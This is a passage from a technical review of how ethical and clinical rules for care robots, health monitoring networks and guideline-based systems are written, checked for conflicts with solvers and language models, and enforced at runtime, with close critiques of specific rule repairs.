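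The manual review probably widened the difference, because a missing rule is harder to notice than a contradiction between two rules that a reader can compare on the page.

The number of insufficiencies also depends on which harms the stakeholders thought to list. ALMI's list has 11, but a comparison with the rules shows that nine each describe a breach of a single existing rule. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the windows when it takes fire safety measures, and the matching harm is taking those measures without opening them. That harm cannot happen while the robot obeys the rule, so the check was bound to pass.

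The tool reported the other two harms on ALMI's list. One was the lack of an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which could happen because the rule allowed five. The other was the robot making no emergency call for a fallen person who is at high risk and occupied. The stakeholders accepted the first and dismissed the second as spurious. The check was therefore informative for two harms out of 11. People who write the list while looking at the rules will tend to repeat them, and a relative who had never seen the rules might well have named different harms.

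Across the nine systems, stakeholders dismissed 6 of the 44 reported insufficiencies as spurious. Feng and colleagues attribute these to harms that stakeholders had described too generally, but the decision was less technical than the word "spurious" suggests. In one discussion, stakeholders had to decide whether letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health is bad behaviour, which a solver cannot settle. ALMI's dismissed harm is similar. Under the original rule, the robot fails to call for help only if the fallen person does not assent. By dismissing the harm, the stakeholders in effect decided that the robot should respect a refusal even when the risk is high. The repository records the decision but gives no reason for it.

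### What the repairs changed

According to Feng and colleagues, 60% of the 87 edits made to repair faults added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. One fault could need several edits. The self-driving car software accounted for 20 of the 52 added rules, and without it, additions made up about half of the edits. In the four health and care systems, additions made up 12 of the 16 edits.

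The most obvious reason is that most of the faults were gaps, which people usually fill by writing something new. Some repairs required new events or measures as well as a new rule. Stakeholders defined 15 of these across the nine systems, and each system must be able to perform, detect or read the ones its rules use. The three faults in the BSN rules led to three new rules and three new definitions. A missing rule can therefore be a sign that the system lacks a capability.

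The ALMI repairs show that an added rule does not always mean one was missing. The repository, hosted by the University of Toronto, contains each rule set as the stakeholders first wrote it and as it stood after validation, so readers can trace the changes line by line.

### Repairing ALMI's fall rule

The repository's fall rule is an earlier version of R3 with no time limits: "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencyServices unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencyServices". The smoke-alarm rule, R21 in the repository, requires a call within 5 minutes. If the user has switched the alarm off and it has not restarted, the robot takes fire safety measures instead.

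In N-Check, a ban with no time limit lasts only for the instant it begins, so the two rules clash in a very narrow case. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot has still not called at minute 5, when the user falls and does not assent. R21 requires the call at that instant because its deadline is expiring, but the fall rule forbids it.

The stakeholders resolved the conflict by deleting the fall rule, defining a new event called AskCallHelp, and writing three rules:

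- When the robot detects a person on the floor, it asks whether to call for help.
- When it asks and the person does not assent, it does not call the emergency services.
- When it asks and the person does not assent, it does not inform the caregiver.

This robot is more considerate because it speaks to the person before deciding anything. It also treats a refusal as covering the caregiver, whom the original formal rule left out. But the definitions in the previous section give the printed rules consequences that are not documented in the repository.

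The most serious problem is that no rule now requires the robot to call for help if the person says yes. The deleted rule contained that duty, but none of the three new rules does. The robot could ask a fallen user whether she wants help, hear her agree, do nothing, and still obey every rule. The plain-English version of the repaired rule in the Normative Requirements Repository also omits the duty. A human reader would probably assume it anyway, but software wouldn't apply it unless a rule stated it.

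The insufficiency check would not find this gap, because the only harm on ALMI's list that involves a missing call after a fall is the one the stakeholders dismissed as spurious. The over-restrictiveness check would not find it either. ALMI's purposes include calling the emergency services for a fallen person at high risk, but this check tests only whether the rules permit such a call, and they do.

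The narrow clash with the smoke alarm also remains. If the user falls just as the deadline expires, the robot must ask its question at that instant, and if the user refuses help, the robot is forbidden to make the call that R21 requires. The new ban on informing the caregiver creates further clashes of the same kind. Two existing rules require the robot to inform the caregiver, one when too long has passed since the last meal and the other when the robot takes fire safety measures. If either duty arises at the moment the user refuses help, the robot has to break a rule.

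In ALMI's other, simpler repair, the stakeholders added a copy of R21 with a 2-minute limit to prevent harm from late calls, and kept the 5-minute original. The original is now redundant, since any call within 2 minutes is also within 5. They could have changed the original limit to 2 minutes instead, which would have counted as refining a rule rather than adding one.

Three of ALMI's four added rules replaced a deleted rule, and the fourth shortened a deadline. The 60% figure overstates how many rules had been missing, because it partly reflects how people prefer to edit. The example also supports the advice of Getir Yaman and colleagues that stakeholders may need to revise and recheck their rules several times. Running the tool again should find the redundancy and the clashes, but not the missing call.

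### How much weight the case studies can bear

The people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the tool, so the developers could not shape the rules to suit it. But both groups had an interest in the tool's success, and the rule writers judged which faults were real and whether the explanations helped. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias but reply that the tool is meant for people who debug their own rules, so those people's opinions are the relevant ones. That is a reasonable defence of the finding that stakeholders understood the reports, but a weaker defence of the claim that the rules improved, because rule writers who overlooked a problem once may overlook it again when they repair the rules.

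The study had no control group, and Feng and colleagues leave a controlled comparison to future work. The manual review is a partial substitute, since the tool found faults that attentive readers had missed. But they do not report how many faults the readers had caught, or whether a second reading with a checklist would have caught the rest. Nobody planted known faults in the rules either, so the results don't show how often the tool misses faults in practice.

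The stakeholders said they would have preferred to skip the manual review and go straight to the tool, which would have saved them at least 10 hours. The case studies do not show that this would be safe. A manual reviewer can also object to a cruel or foolish rule that doesn't conflict with any other rule.

It is also unclear whether any patient took part. Neither list of the eight participants includes a patient, relative or carer, although one of the professionals might also have been one. The Normative Requirements Repository lists the expertise behind the ALMI rules as computer science, engineering, moral psychology and law. It lists much the same fields for the BSN, with a safety analyst and no clinician. Potential users and carers in Barcelona had helped to choose ALMI's tasks, but the repository does not list them among the people who wrote ALMI's rules. For DAISY, researchers asked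 NHS practitioners about AI in triage during July and August 2022 in a separate study, *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage*.

An engineer and safety analyst wrote a rule for the body sensor network (BSN) that the Normative Requirements Repository classes as empathetic. The network must keep tracking a sleeping patient's vital signs even if the sensors are uncomfortable, unless a caregiver can remove them because of the discomfort. A patient who had tried to sleep in the sensors might have asked for an exception that didn't depend on a caregiver. Checking the rule for conflicts wouldn't prompt anyone to consider such an exception, because the rule contains no contradiction.

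### What later studies add

The stakeholders in the nine case studies wanted help while writing the rules, as well as suggestions for repairing them. Kolyakov and colleagues report that the first version of the tool did not point out misspelled names, undefined events or the wrong type of data, so people had to guess why it had rejected their rules. This qualifies the claim that the rule language is accessible to non-programmers, since lawyers and philosophers may find a finished rule easy to read but still struggle to write one that the software accepts.

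Kolyakov and colleagues then tested an improved version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used the old version on some rule sets and the new version on others. All four resolved problems faster with the new version. On average, the published times were about 43% shorter per situational conflict and about 52% shorter per insufficiency with the new version.

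The experiment was too small for these percentages to be reliable, and the text and the results table differ on who started with which version. Each person also worked on different rule sets with each version, so part of the gain could come from easier problems. Automatic completion of typed rules also made some of the difference. Most importantly, both conditions used the tool, so the experiment does not show whether people do better with it than without it. It also did not measure the quality of the repairs, and the ALMI example suggests that a quick repair can leave a patient worse off.

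Getir Yaman and colleagues evaluated their framework on two further examples, a firefighting drone and an assistive healthcare robot. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to help write the rules.

### When a patient changes her consent

In a recent study of the BSN, Silva Junior and colleagues argue that checking rules alone hides the intentions behind them. When two rules conflict, the tool can identify the clauses but has no record of why anyone wanted them. Their method therefore starts with a diagram of three kinds of goal: normative goals, such as respecting consent; functional goals, such as monitoring vital signs; and adaptation goals, which describe how the system should adjust when circumstances change. Engineers break each goal into tasks, and software translates the tasks into SLEEC rules for LEGOS-SLEEC to check.

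The translation follows fixed patterns. For instance, once a task starts, the system must be carrying it out within a time limit, but it can be forbidden from doing so when there is an obstacle. The resulting rule set covers both the system's ordinary work and its ethical limits. The BSN rules in the 2024 study produced no conflicts, perhaps partly because they contained fewer duties that could conflict with the ethical limits.

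The new rule set produced a conflict in a case where a patient switches her consent from full to partial monitoring while the network is starting to track her vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the network to be tracking within 300 seconds of starting the task, but another forbids the tracking when the network applies the new consent. Silva Junior and colleagues call this a blocking situation, in which the new consent invalidates the monitoring but stopping it would defeat the system's purpose.

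The method also records the goal each rule came from. The ban comes from the goal of adjusting to changed consent, and the duty from the goal of monitoring vital signs. The people resolving the conflict can therefore see that they are weighing a patient's autonomy against her protection, which they could not see from two highlighted clauses alone.

The formal details protect the patient less than the description suggests. Like the ban in ALMI's fall rule, the printed ban has no time limit, so the network could lawfully track her outdoors a second after applying the new consent. The formula for the consent goal has a similar weakness:

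For every sensor s, if ConsentStatus = Full and s is not in AuthorizedSensors, then the system does not monitor s.

As printed, this restriction applies only while consent is full. It does not cover a patient who has just reduced her consent to partial, although it seems meant for her. This may be a mistake in the formula, but a checker would accept it because it is consistent.

Two specialists in requirements engineering and the engineer responsible for the BSN then met to negotiate a solution, with the goal diagram and the tool's report in front of them. Deactivating the physical sensors would compromise the system's integrity, a technical constraint that the rules did not show. The engineer also objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the network's main function. The participants agreed that in the partial-monitoring state the network should anonymise the data it collects and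 change how it transmits them. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

Removing the ban resolves the rule conflict but not the patient's objection. She agreed to partial monitoring, but the network still collects her vital signs outdoors. Anonymising the data reduces what an outsider could learn about her, which helps if that was her worry, but not if she simply doesn't want to be monitored on a walk. Anonymising the data may also be hard to reconcile with the network's purpose, because whoever sends an ambulance has to know who it is for.

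Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard ethics", such as non-negotiable safety constraints, from "soft ethics", such as autonomy and privacy, which allow trade-offs. That division made it likely, even before the meeting, that monitoring would take priority over consent. Yet their specification traces the consent goal to healthcare and data-protection regulations as well as medical ethics, which would justify treating at least part of it as a fixed limit. They write that both technical and non-technical stakeholders should be involved when someone withdraws consent, but the three people who discussed her refusal were engineers and requirements specialists, and the paper describes no patient, clinician or lawyer at the negotiation.

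## What tests of language models as rule-writing aids found

A conflict checker treats the names in a rule set as labels without meaning. It treats userAsleep and humanAssents as two separate true-or-false values and counts all four combinations as possible, even though a sleeping patient cannot agree to anything. Researchers have tried using language models to supply missing connections like this one, explain conflicts, suggest repairs and translate clinical text into rules.

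### Links that nobody states

Suppose a care robot has only these two rules about medicines:

- When a medicine is due and the user assents, the robot hands it over within 10 minutes.
- When a medicine is due and the user is asleep, the robot does not hand it over for 30 minutes.

The checker reports a conflict for a user who is asleep and assents. If sleeping people cannot assent, this conflict can never arise. Another pair of rules produces the opposite error:

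- When a medicine is due and the user is asleep, the robot wakes her within 10 minutes.
- When a medicine is due and the user does not assent, the robot does not wake her for 30 minutes.

A sleeping user cannot assent, so the robot can never obey the waking rule without breaking the rule that requires her assent. This is a vacuous conflict, but the check for vacuous conflicts misses it because the solver finds a trace in which the user assents while asleep and the robot wakes her. The check for situational conflicts reports a clash, but only as one that depends on whether she assents.

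Adding a statement that userAsleep and humanAssents exclude each other corrects both results. Whether the statement is true depends on what humanAssents measures. If it records a standing permission, such as a request made the night before, a sleeping user can assent, and the conflict over handing her the medicine is real.

The checker can also miss a conflict when it isn't told how events are related. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives the example of a system that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and must also send the user a warning. The system cannot usefully do both at once, but the checker finds no conflict because the two responses have different names.

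A link works as an extra rule about the world, so it can only reduce the set of traces the checker considers. Adding links can therefore reveal new vacuous conflicts, redundancies and over-restrictive rules, but never a new insufficiency. It can remove an existing insufficiency if the links rule out every trace in which the harm happens. It can also make situational conflicts appear or disappear.

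### Asking a model for the links

The 2024 study used a program called LLM-San to collect links from a language model. The paper identifies the model as GPT-4.0 in one place and ChatGPT in another. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

LLM-San gives the model the grammar of the rule language, the names of all events and measures, and a definition and example of each type of link between them, such as one event always coming before another or one measure implying another. The model has to write a justification before its verdict, which the researchers found made its answers more consistent. They also asked for confidence scores, but these were artificial and changed from run to run.

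LLM-San then checks the proposed links against one another. If the model outputs both that event A always comes before event B and that A and B always happen together, LLM-San drops one of the two links. This check removes contradictions but keeps any false link that is consistent with all the others.

An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist then separately labelled each remaining link as correct or incorrect, with the majority deciding. They had written the rules in the nine case studies and were again co-authors of the paper. The review took from 4 minutes for the body sensor network (BSN) to 30 minutes for the data-processing agreements.

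| System | Links confirmed | Links rejected | New vacuous conflicts | New redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| BSN | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| DAISY | 15 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DressAssist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other five systems | 32 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 50 | 6 | 7 |

The stakeholders confirmed 53 of the 103 links the model proposed, or 51%. The study did not measure how many true links the model missed. The model proposed no links for DressAssist, although that rule set has 54 events and 42 measures, and at least some of them are very likely related.

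Adding the 53 links exposed 13 new faults, and the stakeholders accepted all of them as real. Six were vacuous conflicts, whereas two tools had found none in the original case studies. Both tools had treated every name as independent, so neither could detect a conflict that depended on what the names meant. The paper does not report how many of the earlier faults disappeared after the links were added.

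Some of the new conflicts may be less serious than they sound. N-Check treats a response without a time limit as due immediately, so two such responses to the same trigger conflict once someone states that they cannot happen at the same moment, even if the system could do one after the other. In the paper's example, DAISY must examine a patient's state when it meets the patient. If the meeting and the examination cannot happen at the same moment, the rule conflicts with itself. Allowing 10 minutes for the examination removes the conflict.

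A second experiment covered Tabiat, a phone app for people with chronic lung disease, and Casper, a robot for people with dementia. One group was a philosopher and a psychologist, and the other was a lawyer and a doctor. Each group wrote rules for one system without automated checks, then for the other system with LLM-San and the checker. The model was less accurate than in the first experiment, with the stakeholders confirming 64 of 145 links (44%).

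The group that wrote rules for Casper by a systematic method, but checked them by hand, produced 57 rules with 22 vacuous conflicts, 2 situational conflicts and 12 redundancies. The other group used the tools and finished with 26 rules for Casper and no remaining faults, but took at least twice as long. The groups, professions and methods all differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model. It does show that reading through the rules is not enough for a set as large as 57 rules. The same paper's ad hoc rules for Tabiat contained no conflicts or redundancies, but there were only 19 and they covered fewer of the app's capabilities.

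### Explaining conflicts and suggesting repairs

People still have to repair the faults that a checker finds. In 2025, Kolyakov and colleagues listed repair suggestions as future work for LEGOS-SLEEC. That July, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu presented SLEEC-LLM in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*. SLEEC-LLM adds an unspecified language model to the pairwise checker SLEECVAL.

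In one example, one rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call when the emergency level is low. SLEECVAL reports the conflict as a string of symbols: the fall, two readings of the emergency level, and a series of "tocks", which mark the passing of time. A lawyer or psychologist would struggle to interpret this output.

SLEEC-LLM sends the model the rules, their translation into tock-CSP, the string of symbols and a plain-English description of the system. A template requires the model to return the names of the two rules, a scenario in which they clash, the type of fault, a justification and two possible repairs. The repairs may add, combine, remove or modify rules. In the ALMI demonstration, the researchers submit rules with a deliberate contradiction about an emergency, and the tool explains the scenario and offers two solutions.

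Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool, though the number of participants was not reported. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set containing four deliberate faults. With the model's help, one group repaired the rules for ALMI and the other repaired those for ASPEN, the forest-protection agent. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the model.

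| Rule set | Help from the model | Time | Faults repaired | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | No | Ran out | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| ALMI | Yes | 12.5 min | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| ASPEN | No | Ran out | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| ASPEN | Yes | 25 min | 4 of 4 | 6 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that help from the model cut both the average time and the number of attempts per repair by 63%. The effect is large, but it comes from four sessions. Both groups also used the model first, so tiredness may have made the unaided sessions look worse, or practice may have made them look better. Participants said they felt more confident with the tool, although some of its suggestions had syntax errors.

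The study counted a fault as repaired when the checker stopped reporting it, without assessing whether the new rules still expressed what the stakeholders wanted. In the example about falls, deleting the ban would remove the conflict, but the robot would then have to call an ambulance for a user who had merely slipped. Adding an exception for minor emergencies to the duty would also remove the conflict, but the robot would then be forbidden to call an ambulance for such a user for 2 minutes. The checker would accept either repair, and a user who feels more confident because of a fluent explanation may accept the first one offered.

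The printed example also contains a problem that a conflict check would not report. The rule requires a call within 2 minutes, but its exception for the most serious emergencies repeats the duty to call without the time limit. Under a literal reading in tock-CSP, the rule therefore sets a deadline for moderate emergencies but not for the most serious ones.

### Translating clinical text into rules

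Later experiments have asked newer models to write the rules themselves. Most use clinical guidelines, which may be easier to translate than ethical principles because many already state a condition and an action.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into logic rules. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes this guidance for England and Wales. Claude first listed the medical terms, then listed the relations between them, and finally wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text.

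All the rules were syntactically valid and logically coherent, but accuracy on the lung cancer guidance averaged only about 55%. A simpler method, in which the model wrote the rules in one step, reached about 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results were better on the pancreatic guidance, which had also supplied the examples in the prompts.

Most errors were omissions. The model sometimes left out the word "urgent", and it turned an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct into a rule that omitted the drainage. Either omission could harm a patient, but neither makes the rules inconsistent.

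Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient histories that oncologists had written from real cases. On average, 89% of the guideline rules the system applied to a patient were correct, but it found only 77% of those that should have applied. The system missed rule 1.1.5 for all seven patients to whom it should have applied. The researchers attribute most such errors to the model's extraction of facts from the histories rather than to the rules. They also warn that the logic treats any fact missing from a patient's record as false. ALMI's original fall rule had a similar weakness, since it treated a user who could not answer as one who refused.

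*Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) describes how a language model drafts a formal rule based on HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for an expert to verify. The plain-text version allows a doctor to read a patient's record only if the doctor is that patient's designated physician. Even a perfect translation of this sentence into a formula would deny access to an emergency doctor seeing the patient for the first time, so the expert has to check the sentence as well as the formula.

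In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) combined translation with conflict detection. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to translate 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs used for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, into rules. One author, an expert in medicine and data science, audited 565 rules and judged 80.1% of them exact translations. If errors were independent, both rules in a pair would be exact about 64% of the time.

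Of the 111 errors, 63 involved lost context. For example, a rule drawn from a section on type 2 diabetes might not mention diabetes, so it would apply to everyone and could produce conflicts for patients it was never meant to cover. Other errors included confusing one drug with another, reversing a numerical comparison, and turning "should be considered" into a firm recommendation.

After correcting the rules by hand, Xie and Du found 2,442 pairs that conflict only for patients who meet two partly overlapping sets of conditions. For example, one rule recommends the drug for a patient with diabetes and kidney disease, while another rules it out for a patient with symptoms of low blood pressure. Clinicians might regard many of these pairs as ordinary exceptions rather than disagreements. The number also depends on which conditions can occur together, so unstated links between conditions affect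 it.

Without the manual corrections, the combined system still found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 226 rule pairs, while GPT-5, reading the rules directly, found 19%. This supports using a solver rather than a language model to compare the rules. But the researchers built the test set from their own system's output, which experts then corrected, so it favours their system and provides little evidence about conflicts that the system never proposed.

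### Which errors a checker can catch

A wrong translation changes what a rule means. The checker will reject it if it contains an undefined name, and may expose it if the error creates a conflict or allows a listed harm, but otherwise the error goes undetected. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied this problem in general logic puzzles and reasoning tasks rather than in healthcare. They compared each of 950 translations written by language models with a reference formula. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same verdict for both, although their meanings differed.

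A score based only on the verdict cannot distinguish these translations from correct ones. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a language model to judge whether a translation matches its source. Given one correct and one faulty translation, the model scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, its training depended on reference formulas, which stakeholders do not have while they are still working out what they want.

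Another approach is to translate a rule into logic, back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. By an automatic measure, the English version differed from the original 1.4 to 2.5 times as much when the formulas were not equivalent as when they were. Equivalence is weaker evidence of a correct translation than a mismatch is of an error, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, a round-trip method ranked the correct translation higher only 58% of the time.

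A false link is a mistaken statement about how events or measures relate. If it creates a conflict, the stakeholders have a good chance of noticing it, because the tool highlights the link along with the conflicting rules. A false link that hides a fault is more dangerous. Suppose someone states that a user who has fallen cannot be asleep. The checker would then ignore every trace in which she falls asleep on the floor, including any in which nobody comes to help. No report would mention the link, because the checker would find no fault to explain. Running the checks with and without the proposed links would show which faults disappear when the links are added, and people could then review those faults.

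A repair can also be consistent and still change what the stakeholders meant. Running the checker again will catch new contradictions, but it will catch a change of meaning only if the new rules allow a listed harm or block a listed purpose. A solver could catch more by comparing the old and new rules and searching for behaviour that one set allows and the other forbids. For ALMI's repaired fall rules, this comparison would have found the missing duty by producing a trace in which the user agrees to a call and the robot never makes one. The stakeholders would still have to decide whether they wanted the change, but they could consider a specific fall instead of rereading the formulas.

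## Model checking and robot trials of whether a system obeys its rules

A sound set of rules protects a patient only if the machine follows it. Before deployment, engineers can test whether it does by comparing a model of the robot's software with the rules. They can also use runtime enforcement, in which added software monitors the robot as it works and changes its actions to keep them within the rules. Neither method checks whether the robot's readings of the world are correct, so a robot that mishears a patient can pass every check and still treat her wrongly.

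### Comparing a model of the robot with its rules

Conformance means that a system, or a model of it, behaves as its rules require. To check conformance, Getir Yaman and colleagues use RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. A RoboChart diagram shows the states a robot can be in, such as idle or dressing, the events that move it between states, and the time limits on each step. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation that the pairwise conflict checker uses for rules, and the model checker FDR compares the translated diagram with the rules.

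The model conforms to a rule if every trace of the model matches some trace that the rule allows. The comparison covers only the events that the rule mentions, which must occur in the same order and at the same times. The robot may do anything else in between, so a rule about phone calls doesn't limit how the robot carries a saucepan.

Measures need special treatment because, in tock-CSP, reading the temperature is an event like any other. An ordinary comparison would therefore require the robot to take its readings in the order used by the rule's translation. Getir Yaman and colleagues drop that requirement and instead require that, whenever one of the rule's events occurs, the latest reading of each measure has the same value in both traces. The check then tests whether the robot responds correctly to the facts it has, regardless of how it gets them. Calinescu and colleagues explain that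 a rule about temperature does not oblige engineers to build in a temperature sensor if the robot can get the figure some other way.

FDR checks the model against one rule at a time. This misses no violations, because a robot that obeys each rule separately obeys them all, whereas checking rules in pairs for conflicts can miss some. The size of the robot's model is a bigger problem, since a complicated robot may have too many states for FDR to explore. Getir Yaman and colleagues add that FDR is not optimised for models that include time, and they suggest theorem proving, simulation and testing as alternatives.

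### A late call from the kitchen

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a design for the ALMI robot in which the engineers have accidentally made it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The rule is R3, which gives the robot four minutes to call for help after a fall if the user assents. The tool finds a violation and returns this trace:

| Time | What happens |
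|---|---|
| 1 minute before the fall | The robot tells the user that it is mealtime |
| Just before the fall | The robot starts fetching ingredients |
| Minute 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| Minute 3 | The robot stops fetching ingredients |
| Minute 5 | The robot finds that the user assents and calls emergency support |

The call comes a minute late. The kitchen task takes up three of the five minutes, so stopping it at once would bring the call forward to minute 2. If the design treats smoke alarms the same way, those three minutes alone would also break R2, which allows only two minutes for the call.

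The fault appears only if the user wants help. If she refuses, R3 bans the call for four minutes and requires nothing afterwards, so the same slow robot breaks no rule. An engineer who tested only a fall where the user refuses help, or a fall while the robot stood idle, would miss the fault. FDR covers all these cases, which is its main advantage over a handful of trials. The example is an illustration, and Calinescu and colleagues do not report this fault in the real robot.

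Existing tools can turn a verified RoboChart model into code, which reduces the risk that programmers introduce new mistakes. The proof still depends on the assumptions built into the model about the robot's body and surroundings, as the dressing robot example shows.

### The dressing robot

The 2023 preprint of Getir Yaman and colleagues' 2025 study describes a design for the dressing robot. Experts wrote four rules for it, and the researchers checked a RoboChart model of the design against each one.

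| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish dressing within 2 minutes, or within 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees and 60 seconds if it is below 17 | Satisfied |
| 2 | Open the curtains within 60 seconds of a request, but refuse within 30 seconds if the user is underdressed, unless her distress is above medium, in which case open them within 60 seconds | Satisfied |
| 3 | Call support after a fall, unless the user does not assent | Satisfied |
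| 4 | If dressing is abandoned, agree on a retry within 2 minutes, or else call support unless the user does not assent | Violated |

The result for Rule 1 depends on the modellers' assumption about how long dressing takes. FDR showed that the software meets the limits if that assumption holds, but a user with a stiff shoulder may need longer.

Rule 3 has no deadline, so in tock-CSP a robot that waited an hour after a fall before calling support would also satisfy it.

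Rule 4 failed because it conflicted with a requirement outside the four rules. The design engineer had decided that the robot should call support within one minute if the user falls and agrees to a call. In FDR's counterexample, the user falls and agrees, but dressing is abandoned before the call goes through. The robot has to call within a minute to meet the engineer's requirement, but Rule 4 blocks the call for two minutes to give the user a chance to agree to a retry.

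Rule 4 contains no such ban in plain English, and most people would read it as leaving the robot free to phone about a fall. The ban comes from the translation into tock-CSP, which blocks other events in the same way that produced the conflict between the drone's rules. The tool has still found a problem worth fixing, because a single event, SupportCalled, stands for two different calls.

Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest either relaxing the one-minute deadline or defining separate events for a call about a fall and a call about dressing. Separate events seem better, since relaxing the deadline could leave a fallen user waiting two minutes because of a rule about dressing.

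The design also has a flaw that the check could not detect, because the check only tests whether the design follows the rules as written. As the preprint describes it, the robot opens the curtains after every fall without checking whether the user is dressed, and someone who falls while dressing may well be undressed. The design still satisfies Rule 2, which applies only when somebody asks for the curtains to be opened.

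In the preprint's prose, the robot refuses to open the curtains for a highly distressed user, which would break Rule 2. FDR found that Rule 2 was satisfied, so the prose is probably wrong.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) takes the other approach. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, wraps around the robot's own software and needs no model of how that software makes decisions. The paper's example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot guides patients through exercises, reminds them about meals, and receives their heart rate, activity level and glucose trends from a smartwatch.

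SLEEC@run.time works in a loop that engineers call monitor-analyse-plan-execute:

1. The monitor collects the robot's readings and converts them into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. The enforcer analyses the situation and plans a response. It passes the conditions to an abstract state machine that contains the rules, and the machine works out what each rule requires.
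3. The executor turns the required responses into tasks and sends them to the robot's task manager, which puts them ahead of anything it had already planned.

An abstract state machine is a program made of statements of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". For a rule with trigger c0, exceptions c1 and c2, and responses o0, o1 and o2, it contains:

- If c0 and not c1, do o0.
- If c0 and c1 and not c2, do o1.
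- If c0 and c1 and c2, do o2.

The rules are kept separate from the robot's software, so a centre could upload a new set while the robot is running if patients or circumstances change. Every new set needs checking for conflicts again, and the checks here are lighter than a solver's. De Sanctis and colleagues run the machine on random inputs and look for broken invariants, which are statements that must always hold, such as that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. They also review the model for contradictory updates and for rules that can never apply. Somebody has to write each invariant, so the checks may miss a pair of incompatible actions that nobody thought of.

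The published rule syntax also has no way to ban an action for a set period, which ALMI's rule R3 requires. To express the ban, engineers would have to treat "refrain from calling for four minutes" as an action.

### Nine rules for patients with diabetes

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot. Their state machine follows the nested reading of "unless" proposed by Troquard and colleagues, in which an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold.

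The choice between this reading and the one in the York researchers' rule language could affect a patient at mealtimes. If she is not ready to eat, the robot reminds her. If she is asleep, it gently wakes her, and alerts a nurse if it has not woken her within five minutes. If she is in REM sleep, the stage in which most dreaming happens, it leaves her asleep and informs a nurse. In the last exception, the robot alerts the nurse if she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. The table shows what each reading requires for a patient who is at risk and not ready for her meal.

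| Patient's state | Nested reading (SLEEC@run.time) | Last exception takes priority (York) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Remind her to eat | Alert the nurse |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wake her, and alert the nurse if this takes more than 5 minutes | Alert the nurse |
| In REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |

Under the nested reading, the risk of hypoglycaemia changes the robot's behaviour only if the patient is in REM sleep, when the rule would have had it inform a nurse anyway. Probably nobody wanted this. The robot's ordinary monitoring software may still alert staff to abnormal glucose readings, but this rule would not trigger an alert.

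In the exercise rule, De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately make the robot check for physical problems only after a patient has done too few repetitions and has already had some encouragement, so that it does not interrupt a session over a passing lack of motivation. They accept that the robot's ordinary software must handle severe physical problems outside the rules, which means a patient's safety depends partly on behaviour that checking the rules does not cover.

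Another rule appears to have a condition the wrong way round. When a patient who wants privacy is ready to start training but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. The printed rule then adds "unless permission was not asked in which case do nothing", so the robot would ask only if it had already asked.

Four academics had reviewed the rules in interviews, and three had suggested changes to this one. All four had published on SLEEC methods and worked in areas related to computer science. They found the rules generally clear and correct, but disagreed about why the robot should refuse to share a patient's data without her consent. One saw this as a legal requirement, while two saw it as respect for her autonomy. The researchers adopted the legal view.

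One reviewer also helped write a new rule, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired unless she has said she prefers to exercise in silence. None of the reviewers was a clinician or a patient. A clinician might have pointed out that tiredness in someone with diabetes can be a symptom of low blood sugar.

### What the trials measured

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases, each with random values for the conditions in the nine rules, and fed them to the system in place of real sensor readings. The system responded as expected in all 750 cases.

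De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected responses from the same rules and the same reading of "unless" that the software uses. The test therefore shows that the software computes what the rules require. The software would still pass if the condition about the door were reversed in the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues present the result as evidence that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles, but this holds only as far as the nine rules express those principles.

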